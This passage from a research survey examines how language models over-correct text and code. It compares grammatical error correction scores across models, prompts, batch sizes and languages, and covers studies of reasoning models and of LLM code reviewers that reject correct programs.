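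| Benchmark | No limit | Length limit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| All questions | 44.2 | 14.8 |

Hakim concludes that the larger models could answer correctly but made mistakes by saying too much. The limit is like telling an editor what to leave alone, and it mostly helped the models that were doing too much. It made no real difference on BoolQ, where Hakim thinks a good answer needs some elaboration.

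The size of the effect is less certain. Hakim selected these questions because large models had done badly on them, so some improvement was likely under any new prompt. By the same logic, the small models should have done worse the second time. They lost only 3 points while the large models gained 26, which suggests that much of the effect is real. Hakim also chose the large models for this experiment partly because they tended to overelaborate, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound.

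Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for similar reversals in models that answer questions about images. They compared smaller and larger models from the same family, 19 models in all, on individual types of question. They counted a reversal when the smaller model got at least five more questions right than the larger one. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all comparisons.

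When they asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller model's median lead across the 375 cases fell from eight questions to zero, though it still led by at least five questions in 96 cases. The larger models recovered 44% of the questions they had lost, but the gap also narrowed partly because the smaller models did worse with reasoning in 251 of the 375 cases.

Most of the reversals also did not extend across a whole model family. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in a family, the smaller one was at least five questions ahead in just 9 of 666 comparisons. Accuracy often rose and fell several times between the smallest and largest models, so a small model's win over the next size up may reflect only one of these fluctuations.

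## Correcting learners' English: how the prompt changes the ranking of models

Most research on over-correction by chatbots uses essays by people learning English, because annotators have already corrected thousands of them. In tests published in 2026, a model with 8 billion parameters scored above leading models from OpenAI and Google when all had a bare prompt, but well below them once the prompt explained what to leave alone. This reversal didn't happen with every leading model or on every set of essays, and it depends partly on how the score weighs needless changes against missed errors.

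### Early tests of GPT models

Three early studies, all from 2023, tested OpenAI's models on this task: *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* by Fang, Yang and colleagues, *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* by Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues, and *Exploring Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Grammatical Error Correction* by Loem, Kaneko and colleagues. According to a summary by Davis and colleagues, the models set new records on JFLEG, where the references are fluent rewrites, but did worse than older, specially trained systems on essays from CoNLL-2014 and the BEA-2019 competition, where the references are minimal edits. In samples of about 100 sentences, human raters preferred the GPT versions, and some of the apparently needless changes fixed errors that the annotators had missed.

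Loem and colleagues also varied the instruction, using ten prompts that asked for a correction, ten misleading ones that asked for something like a paraphrase, and ten irrelevant ones, such as a request to translate the sentence into Japanese. Karpo and Chernodub credit them with showing that wording alone can switch a GPT model between minimal and fluency edits.

Davis and colleagues then tested seven open models and three commercial ones, giving each model whichever of their prompts had worked best for it on practice data. The table shows four of these models. FCE is a set of essays by intermediate learners, corrected with minimal edits. The FCE and CoNLL-2014 figures are F0.5 scores out of 100, while the JFLEG figures measure overlap with fluent rewrites, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

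| Model | FCE (minimal edits) | CoNLL-2014 (minimal edits) | JFLEG (fluency edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 46.3 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 45.6 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 45.4 | 57.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.2 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

FCE and JFLEG rank the four models in opposite orders. FLAN-T5, the smallest of the three open models, did well on FCE by being cautious. On a practice set of the same kind of essays, 62% of its changes were right and it fixed 21% of the errors. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, fixed 43% of the errors, but only 30% of its changes were right. FLAN-T5 came far behind the others on CoNLL-2014, where caution didn't help it.

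The results also don't show that the strongest model does worst at minimal edits. Davis and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4 only on the three practice sets, and it led on all of them, including the two with minimal-edit references.

Every model whose results were broken down by type of error did much better on some types than on others. The three best open and commercial models on the test sets scored about 77 on spelling but only 22 to 26 on replacing one verb with another. Choosing a verb is a matter of word choice, where the reference corrections tend to omit valid options and it's often unclear whether the original was wrong.

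### A small model ahead, then behind

Karpo and Chernodub ran a similar comparison on newer models. They tested a top commercial model and a cheaper one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Their bare prompt requests a version "with all grammatical and spelling errors fixed" and tells the model to copy any sentence that has no errors. The detailed prompt sets limits, lists 25 types of error and gives eight worked examples. Along with the detailed prompt, the models received between 5 and 60 sentences at a time instead of one, depending on what had worked best for each on practice essays. These are the F0.5 scores on CoNLL-2014:

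| Model | Bare prompt | Detailed prompt, several sentences at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.3 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3-Flash | 48.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 |

With the bare prompt, Qwen3-8B was about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, but with the detailed prompt it was 9 points behind GPT-5.4 and nearly 8 behind Gemini 3.1-Pro.

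With the detailed prompt, Qwen3-8B fell behind because it fixed only 29% of the errors, while the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, fixed about half. Over-correction doesn't explain the gap, since 72% of Qwen3-8B's changes were right, compared with 69% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Gemini 3.1-Pro. Once all three models were editing cautiously, their scores depended mostly on how many errors they could find.

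Claude Opus 4.6 is the main exception. It led by more than 6 points under the bare prompt, so a strong model doesn't have to over-correct when given little guidance. On the BEA-2019 practice essays, 58% of its changes under that prompt were right, compared with 45% for Qwen3-8B. A difference in post-training might explain this, but the companies publish too little about it for outsiders to check.

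The small model's lead also shrinks or disappears on other essays. On the BEA-2019 test set, the gains that Karpo and Chernodub report imply bare-prompt scores of about 56.1 for Qwen3-8B and 56.5 for Gemini 3.1-Pro, effectively a tie. With the detailed prompt and several sentences at a time, Qwen3-8B scored 67.7, Gemini 3.1-Pro 72.9 and GPT-5.4 73.3. Even with one sentence at a time, GPT-5.4 beat Qwen3-8B by 55.5 to 48.5 on the practice essays with the detailed prompt.

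These results don't establish inverse scaling, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of these models and Qwen3-8B was also trained differently. Comparing models from the same company removes some of those differences.

Anthropic's stronger model beat its cheaper one under both prompts. Google's two models were level under the bare prompt, and the stronger one led by 1.7 points under the detailed prompt. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, led GPT-5.4 by almost 4 points under the bare prompt and by nearly 2 under the detailed one. GPT-4.1-mini is also about a year older, and GPT-5.4 reasons before it answers, so something other than size could explain the gap. Karpo and Chernodub ran each configuration only once, so differences of a point or less may well be chance.

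The newest OpenAI model in these tests dates from March 2026. The comparison could give different results with later models, particularly if their developers have trained them to edit more sparingly.

### What each part of the prompt did

The detailed prompt combined several changes, so Karpo and Chernodub tried to separate their effects by testing five prompts on 4,384 practice sentences from BEA-2019, giving the models one sentence at a time. All but the bare prompt contained limits such as "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits" and "Do NOT improve fluency beyond fixing errors". Those four differed only in whether they also included the worked examples, the error list, or both.

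Each cell below gives F0.5, followed by precision and recall in brackets:

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 45.6 (45, 47) | 50.4 (50, 54) | 56.2 (58, 51) |
| Limits | 46.7 (56, 28) | 54.2 (66, 32) | 55.8 (70, 31) |
| Limits and error list | 44.5 (53, 27) | 53.9 (63, 34) | 56.6 (68, 34) |
| Limits and examples | 49.0 (58, 30) | 55.5 (63, 37) | 58.8 (66, 41) |
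| Limits, examples and error list | 48.6 (58, 30) | 54.8 (63, 36) | 59.3 (67, 41) |

The limits gave most models their largest gain. They raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. They also made the models miss more errors, with recall falling by 6 to 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 54% of the errors without the limits and 32% with them.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the user. Under F2, which favors recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score 53 with the bare prompt and 36 with the limits. A writer who plans to check every suggestion and wants to miss as few errors as possible might prefer the bare prompt. The limits make more sense if nobody will check the changes.

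The eight worked examples recovered some of the lost recall for six of the seven models and added 1.3 to 3.0 points of F0.5 for most models. They helped Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 4.6 more than the limits had, perhaps because examples show what to fix as well as what to leave alone. In two of the eight pairs, the output is identical to the input. One of these pairs keeps a sentence that begins with the clumsy phrase "Like what was once, I have no doubt", which shows that clumsy phrasing may stay.

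Karpo and Chernodub took the examples from real annotated essays, so they include some of the annotators' own mistakes. One "correction" contains the phrase "than say saying something stupid". The effect of using cleaner examples is unknown.

The error list was the least useful part of the prompt. Adding it to a prompt that already had limits and examples helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that the strongest models treat the list as a strict boundary and that it is noise for the others. That doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 also did slightly worse with it.

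The list's content may be part of the problem. Its error types include wrong choices of adjective, adverb, noun and verb, and one example replaces *speedily* with *quickly*. This could easily lead a model to swap synonyms, which the limits are supposed to prevent.

A short instruction can also work well without any of these additions. In *Instruction-following LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Türker and Eryiğit (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for minimal edits and gave it no examples. Karpo and Chernodub report that it scored 67.05 on CoNLL-2014. Their own best score on those essays was 67.08, which they reached by giving Gemini 3.1-Pro several sentences at a time, with a prompt refined through many rounds of testing.

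On BEA-2019, the score with the short instruction was only 64.9, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.6 with a refined prompt and batches of sentences. So the value of a long prompt differs greatly between two tests both meant to measure minimal editing.

### Correcting several sentences at once

Developers usually put several sentences in one request to save time and money. To measure how this affects editing, Karpo and Chernodub kept the detailed prompt fixed and gave the models numbered lists of 1, 2, 5, 15, 30, 60 or 120 practice sentences to correct. The table compares the two extremes:

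| Model | Sentences left untouched, 1 at a time | Sentences left untouched, 120 at a time | Recall, 1 at a time | Recall, 120 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 80.7% | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.7% | 49.2% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 47.0% | 48% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.6% | 48.0% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 51.3% | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3-Flash | 32.2% | 34.8% | 53% | 53% |
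| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 33.8% | 50.5% | 52% | 38% |

Given 120 sentences at a time, Qwen3-8B left four fifths of the sentences unchanged and fixed about one error in nine. Its best F0.5 was 50.7, with 5 sentences at a time, compared with 48.5 for single sentences and 33.6 for 120.

The commercial models gained between 1 and 4 points at their best batch size, which was 15 sentences for the three top models and 30 or 60 for the cheaper ones. This is a useful gain, and batching also lowers the cost. But the gain is much smaller than the change in the number of untouched sentences might suggest, because the models made fewer real corrections as well as fewer needless ones.

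Larger batches also lowered a separate fluency score. A sentence scores +1 if the model made it more fluent while keeping it close to the original, 0 if the model left it unchanged, and −1 otherwise. When the batch size rose from 1 sentence to 120, the average score fell from 0.44 to 0.16 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.54 to 0.35 for Gemini 3.1-Pro.

Some of that decline is automatic, because every sentence a model leaves alone scores zero. Dividing each model's score by the share of sentences it changed gives a rough score per changed sentence. For Qwen3-8B this rises from about 0.78 to 0.82, so its remaining edits were no worse than before. For Gemini 3.1-Pro it falls from 0.82 to 0.70, which suggests some real loss of quality.

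Karpo and Chernodub call their limited-attention hypothesis "attention dilution". A language model uses attention to weigh the tokens it has seen when it calculates the next one, and attention is limited because the weights have to add up to 1. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model given a single sentence has enough attention left for style, while a model given a long list responds only to the clearest errors.

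They call this a conjecture, and they didn't examine any model's internals to test it. The two exceptions count somewhat against it. Gemini 3-Flash hardly changed its behavior, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more changes per sentence in large batches, not fewer. If dilution were a general consequence of how attention works, it should affect those models too, unless something in their design or training compensates for it.

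Other explanations are possible. For instance, a model working through a list has its earlier answers in its context, and a run of unchanged sentences may make it more likely to leave the next one unchanged.

A direct test would keep the prompt's length constant and vary its content. Karpo and Chernodub propose something close to this for practical reasons. A user with only one sentence to correct could pad the request with other faulty sentences and discard their corrections. If padding with unrelated text worked equally well, dilution would be a more plausible explanation.

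### The same reversal in Ukrainian

Over-correction can be worse in languages that models know less well. *GPT-3.5 for Grammatical Error Correction* (Katinskaia and Yangarber, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 generally preserved the meaning of English sentences but often changed it substantially in Czech, German, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The model's F0.5 on a Ukrainian minimal-edit test was only 27.4.

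Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *How Far Can Prompting Go for Minimal-Edit Ukrainian Grammatical Error Correction?*, returned to that test with twelve newer models. The study is useful for English too, because it tried worked examples without limits, a combination missing from the English experiments. These are F0.5 scores for four of the models, with one sentence at a time:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1-Pro |
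|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 41.1 | 40.2 | 47.3 | 44.0 |
| Examples only | 47.1 | 49.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Detailed rules only | 47.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| Examples and detailed rules | 48.0 | 59.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

GPT-4.1-mini started about a point ahead of GPT-5.4 and finished almost 12 points behind. Examples alone put GPT-5.4 ahead, and the rules then made its lead much larger.

GPT-4.1-mini's lead under the bare prompt comes partly from the scoring, which gives precision more weight than recall. Its precision was slightly higher than GPT-5.4's (39% against 37%), but GPT-5.4 fixed more of the errors (63% against 52%). Under F1, which weights precision and recall equally, GPT-5.4 would have led even with the bare prompt, by 46.5 to 44.6.

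GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.1-mini than GPT-5.4 is, because the two 4.1 models belong to the same generation and neither reasons before answering. Under the bare prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 39.8, only 1.3 points below GPT-4.1-mini, again with higher recall and lower precision. A weaker model doesn't always edit better under a bare prompt, since Lapa, an open model built for Ukrainian, scored 24.1.

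Besides forbidding synonym swaps and any change the model was unsure about, the detailed rules listed 16 kinds of error to fix and explained conventions such as when a preposition changes its form to suit the next word. Because those conventions are hard to explain in English, Karpo and Chernodub wrote the rules in Ukrainian, while the bare prompt and the examples-only prompt in the table were in English. The change of language probably doesn't explain the improvement, because translating the bare prompt into Ukrainian lowered the scores of the GPT, Gemini and Kimi models by about 1 to 6 points and helped only the Claude models and Lapa.

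Comparing the bare and detailed Ukrainian prompts removes the language difference. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.4's precision rose from 33% to 57%, while its recall barely fell, from 65% to 63%. The model dropped many needless changes and kept nearly all the good ones. If the rules had only made it more reluctant to change anything, it should have missed many more errors, as the models did in English when given general limits. This suggests that GPT-5.4 could already distinguish errors from matters of taste, and that under the bare prompt it was doing a broader job than the test rewarded. The result fits the idea that a strong model does a different, easier task until someone specifies the intended one.

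GPT-4.1-mini gained much less from the same rules. Its precision rose from 37% to 47%, and its recall stayed about the same. It may be less able to apply a long list of conventions or to recognize where they apply.

The needless changes that remained show how hard it is to state every limit on what a model may change. In the 1,274 test sentences, Karpo and Chernodub found about 49 unnecessary changes to dashes, 40 changes to dialogue from one acceptable punctuation style to another, and 30 replacements of ordinary words with more literary ones, such as "is situated" for "is located". Adding one rule stopped the changes to dialogue, but no rule could cover all the Ukrainian words that have two correct forms, one of which the models tended to prefer.

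Karpo and Chernodub attribute these patterns to habits learned from English. That may be right for some of them, but it doesn't explain the dialogue changes well, because there the model applied a real Ukrainian convention to text that didn't need it. Models also swap synonyms in English.

A trained system still held the record on this test, at 73.1. Its lead may be partly due to scoring against a fixed reference correction. In *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2026) instead scored systems against the closest valid correction, and GPT-4 outperformed the traditional systems in almost every language they tested.

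### Refining the prompt automatically

In both studies, Karpo and Chernodub also used a language model to improve the prompt. For English, they had Claude Opus 4.6 find the types of error that lost a model the most points on the practice essays, propose one new rule or example, and test it. They kept a change only if the score went up. They did this separately for Qwen3-8B and each of the three cheaper commercial models, trying about a hundred prompts per model. They then gave each company's stronger model the prompt developed for that company's cheaper model.

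Gemini 3.1-Pro had the best result in Karpo and Chernodub's English tests, where its score on BEA-2019 rose from 72.9 to 78.3. The best single model trained for the task had scored 78.7. Qwen3-8B reached 68.8. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) got about the same score from it by running it eight times and taking a vote on each edit, a method whose results depend less on the prompt's wording.

Some of this improvement comes from learning the annotators' habits. The refined prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 contain detailed rules for splitting two sentences joined by a comma, and the Sonnet prompt also has rules for when to add a comma after an opening phrase. The rules are reasonable, but many careful editors would apply them less strictly. On CoNLL-2014, which has different annotators, the refined prompts lowered the scores of GPT-4.1-mini and both Claude models by less than a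 point and raised the other four models' scores by 1.5 to 4.8 points. Both sets of essays have been at least partly public for years, so the commercial models may have seen some of them during training.

A prompt that improves one model's corrections can make another's worse. For Ukrainian, Karpo and Chernodub refined a prompt on GPT-4.1-mini, which raised that model's score from 48.0 to 54.8. When they gave the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of errors it fixed fell from 50% to 38%, and its score fell by almost 6 points. Another Ukrainian prompt, refined on Gemini 3-Flash, worked well for Gemini 3.1-Pro, which scored 69.2, but the model no longer made any correct changes to prepositions, conjunctions or the voice of verbs. Those errors are rare in the test, so the loss hardly affected the overall score.

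The worst mismatch was in English. The prompt refined for Gemini 3-Flash, which includes the warning "Every unnecessary edit is a mistake," raised Gemini's score on the practice essays from 55.2 to 59.0. When Karpo and Chernodub gave the same prompt to Qwen3-8B, the model fixed only 7% of the errors and its score fell from 50.7 to 23.6. Its precision stayed at 61%, so the few changes it still made were no more reliable than before.

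## Does reasoning or explaining first reduce over-correction?

Asking a model to think before it edits seems like an obvious remedy, since a model that examines each phrase might notice that most of them need no change. The results are mixed, partly because people often treat three different methods as one:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | "Go through this sentence step by step and decide what, if anything, is wrong. Then write the corrected sentence." |
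| Using a reasoning model | "Correct this sentence," sent to a model that its developers trained to reason before it answers |
| Asking for a verdict, an explanation and a fix | "Is this sentence correct? Answer yes or no. If no, explain why and fix it." |

The order matters because each token a model writes can depend only on what came before it. With the first two methods, the reasoning precedes the edit and can change it. With the third, the model answers yes or no before explaining, so the explanation can't improve the verdict. The request for an explanation and a fix can still influence the verdict because it is in the prompt.

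### Chain-of-thought in text correction

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?*, found that a chain-of-thought prompt raised ChatGPT's F0.5 from 50.3 to 51.7 on CoNLL-2014 and from 34.4 to 36.1 on BEA-2019. However, the prompt told the model to correct errors "step by step" but give the corrected version "directly without any explanations", so it didn't ask for written reasoning. It also specified an output format, which could easily account for a gain of one or two points, because the plain prompt had produced disorganized answers that people had to sort out by hand. Over-correction hardly changed, and only about a third of the model's changes on BEA-2019 matched the reference.

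Fang and colleagues then added worked examples, and the CoNLL-2014 score rose to 53.2 with three examples. But they added examples only to the chain-of-thought prompt, so the result doesn't show what the score would have been with the same examples and no chain of thought.

Mu, Wang and Cui (2024) found in *大语言模型在中文文本纠错任务的评测 (Evaluation of large language models for Chinese text error correction tasks)* that combining worked examples with chain-of-thought did best among several prompting strategies. That ranking doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples. They also concluded that the models still over-corrected, because recall was at least 14 points higher than the baseline systems'. High recall alone is weak evidence of over-correction, since a model can find more errors without making more needless changes.

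A better comparison comes from *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which includes a test of worked examples with and without explanations. These are ChatGPT's scores with human explanations, where W&I is another collection of learner writing:

| Worked examples | CoNLL-2014 | W&I | JFLEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 52.3 | 40.1 | 55.3 |
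| Explanation before the correction | 55.2 | 51.2 | 61.7 |
| Explanation after the correction | 54.8 | 51.5 | 61.5 |

The explanations improved results by 2.5 to 11 points, and putting them before or after the correction made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. An explanation the model writes after its correction can't have guided it, so most of the benefit probably came from the explanations in the examples, which made the task clearer.

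In *EXCGEC* (2024), a study of correcting Chinese sentences, fine-tuned models that corrected a sentence and then explained the changes always scored higher than those that explained first. A flawed explanation tended to lead to a flawed correction.

### Looking for an error before correcting it

In *A Chunk-based Chain of Thought Prompting Method for Mitigating Over-Correction*, Chang and Zhu (2025) split the task into three requests. They first ask the model which of seven types of grammatical error a Chinese sentence contains. They then have it divide the sentence into chunks and locate the errors in them, and finally ask for a correction with as few changes as possible.

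They give the example of a sentence about a father called Li Hua. Its grammatical error is near the end, where "so" should be "he". When the model corrected the sentence directly, it also moved the father's name to the beginning. The three-step version kept the original order and only replaced "so" with "he".

They also tested the parts of the method separately. These are the results for DeepSeek-V2.5, a general-purpose model, on learners' sentences:

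| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | 30.2 | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Chunks only | 30.9 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Error types only | 33.2 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| Error types and chunks | 36.8 | 30.0 | 35.2 |

Naming the error types first raised both precision and recall, so the model wasn't simply making fewer changes. This is better evidence for reasoning than the English results, because here the model writes out its analysis before correcting. The gain was smaller for GPT-4o mini, whose F0.5 rose by only one point with the full method.

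Much of the over-correction also remained. On 1,000 sentences from native speakers' language exams, DeepSeek-V2.5's needless changes fell from 921 to 765, while missed errors stayed about the same. Needless changes to word order fell by 41%, but those to which words go together fell by only 2%. Word choice is the hardest part, as it was in English.

In a simpler design, the model first checks only whether a sentence contains an error, and is asked for a correction if it finds one. Suppose the first step wrongly flags 30% of correct sentences, and the second needlessly changes 60% of the correct sentences it receives. Together they would change 18% of correct sentences instead of 60%. In practice the reduction is likely to be smaller, because the sentences that a model wrongly flags are probably the same ones it would have changed anyway. The design also leaves errors uncorrected when the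 first step misses them.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ASR-EC Benchmark*, tried this on Chinese speech transcripts with three models of 6 or 7 billion parameters. In one set of longer transcripts, 11.7% of the characters were wrong before correction. Baichuan2 raised this to 34.1% with direct correction and 25.5% with the two-step version. ChatGLM3 did slightly better with two steps, going from 24.6% to 23.0%, but Qwen did worse, going from 25.6% to 27.3%. All six results were worse than leaving the transcripts alone. These are small and fairly old models, but they show that a detection step doesn't help much if the model is bad at recognizing correct text.

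### Models with built-in reasoning

Reasoning models might be expected to do better, since their developers trained them to work through problems at length. Qu, Tang and Wu (2023), in *Evaluating the Capability of Large-scale Language Models on Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, found the opposite in a revised version that covers models up to early 2025. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with general models from the same companies:

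| Model | Learners' text: precision | Recall | F0.5 | Native speakers' exams: precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (general) | 31.1 | 37.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 20.3 | 35.4 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 36.1 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | 22.6 | 30.9 | 23.9 | 9.5 | 16.1 | 10.4 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 21.3 | 31.9 | 22.8 | 8.2 | 19.4 | 9.3 |

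Both reasoning models had lower precision, and in three of the four comparisons they had higher recall, so they usually found more errors but made more needless changes. On the native speakers' exams, DeepSeek-R1 would score 30 and DeepSeek-V3 28 under F2, which gives recall more weight than precision.

The result for OpenAI's models also depends on whether the scoring software counts changes to characters, as in the table, or changes to words. When Qu and colleagues counted changes to words, o3-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini on all four of their datasets, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Their conclusion that general models are better at this task is therefore well supported for DeepSeek's models but not for OpenAI's.

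These comparisons can't show that reasoning caused the worse results, because the two models in each pair also differ in training. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model avoids this problem. *agentic-ger* (2026) did this with models that restore technical terms in speech transcripts. Reasoning lowered the error rate for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B in all four combinations of language and speech recognizer, but made almost no difference to Qwen3.8-Flash. With reasoning on, Gemma4-31B produced about 15 times as much output and took almost 14 times as long on one set of Chinese transcripts. The test counted errors in technical terms, so it didn't measure needless changes to the rest of the transcript.

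Reasoning models may over-correct because their training encourages them to look for mistakes. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), such models correct themselves in about 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for similar models without that training. This helps with mathematics problems, but it could lead a model to find mistakes in text that was fine when it works as an editor. The link is speculative because the study measured how models correct their own work.

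Long reasoning can also make a model too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of math problems, a 3-billion-parameter judge's accuracy fell from 96% to 85.5% when its token limit was raised from 10 to 8,192. The judge tended to follow a plausible but wrong solution and then accept its answer. But on a test of what pronouns refer to, more room for reasoning raised another small model's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

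### A verdict followed by an explanation and a fix

The strongest evidence that explanations can do harm comes from code review. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models had to decide, without running each program, whether it met its written requirement.

The first of the three prompts asked only for a yes or no on whether the program met the requirement. The second also asked for a short explanation of the answer. The third asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

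The table covers HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct programs the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of faulty programs it accepted.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
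| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the full prompt made every model reject more correct programs and accept fewer faulty ones. This looks more like a stricter standard than a loss of ability. Results were similar on MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems. Across the three prompts, average false rejections rose from 53% to 61% to 70%, while false acceptances fell from about 6% to 4%.

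Whether the stricter standard is worthwhile depends on how many programs are faulty. If 100 out of 1,000 are, GPT-4o would wrongly reject about 236 correct programs under the verdict-only prompt and miss two faulty ones. Under the full prompt, it would wrongly reject about 659 and miss none. Few development teams would accept about 423 more wrong rejections to catch two more faulty programs, though some might if a single bug could be disastrous.

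A false rejection leads to an edit when the model also has to supply a fix. In 48% of 4,190 explanations for false rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, and in another 14% it relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Models rarely complained about style or speed, whereas much of the over-correction in essays comes from a preference for smoother wording.

Jin and Chen counted 61 cases in which GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of them, the model rejected the program and then gave an explanation that supported accepting it. It might have reached the right verdict in those cases if it had written the explanation first.

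Small differences in the table may be noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the full prompt in a later experiment, apparently from a separate run. In that set, Gemini's false-rejection rate on HumanEval was 25.0%, not 34.1%, making it no higher than under the verdict-only prompt. Claude's was 46.0% instead of 36.0%. GPT-4o's large increase appeared in both sets.

### Removing the fix or testing it

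In an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, the same researchers (Jin and Chen, 2025) tried to solve the problem with two prompts that don't ask for a fix. One tells the model to list everything the program is required to do, check the program against each item, and then decide. The other tells it to summarize what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and compare the two.

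The table gives the percentage of correct HumanEval programs that each model accepted:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 11.0 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| Verdict only | 52.4 | 59.1 | 78.0 |
| List the demands and check each | 72.0 | 67.7 | 82.9 |
| Describe both and compare | 85.4 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Dropping the request for a fix can't fully explain these gains, because the verdict-only prompt doesn't ask for a fix either. The new prompts beat it in 14 of 18 comparisons across three sets of programs, tied once and did worse three times. They differ from it mainly in making the model analyze the program before it decides.

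The 2025 study doesn't show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgment or just made them more lenient. It used only correct programs, so a prompt that made a model accept everything would have scored 100%. The 2026 study included the faulty programs needed to tell the difference, but it didn't test these prompts.

In 2026, Jin and Chen instead kept the request for a fix and used the proposed fix to check the model's verdict. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. If both versions pass and behave the same way, the filter changes the verdict to yes, since the fix was unnecessary. It does the same if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more chances to judge the program.

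On average, the filter lowered false rejections from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases because some faulty programs pass the available tests. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, they rose from 0% to 1.8%.

These figures probably overstate how useful the filter would be in ordinary code review. The filter relies on the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass by design, so running those tests alone would have produced few or no false rejections. The original task was to judge programs without tests. A fairer trial would use only tests that a model writes from the requirement.

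### Does asking for a fix imply that something is wrong?

Jin and Chen think that models assume a program has defects when asked to explain and repair it, much as a request for a correction implies a fault. Some of the evidence supports this. When they added a request for a fix to the prompt that already asked for an explanation, false rejections rose on HumanEval and MBPP for every model except Llama, although Gemini's increase disappeared in the second set of results.

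*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) uses such wording to produce over-correction on purpose. The first stage of its grammar correction system tells a model to "find as many errors as you can", and a later stage removes the bad changes. The researchers also dropped an instruction to preserve the sentence's structure, so the new wording isn't solely responsible for the extra edits.

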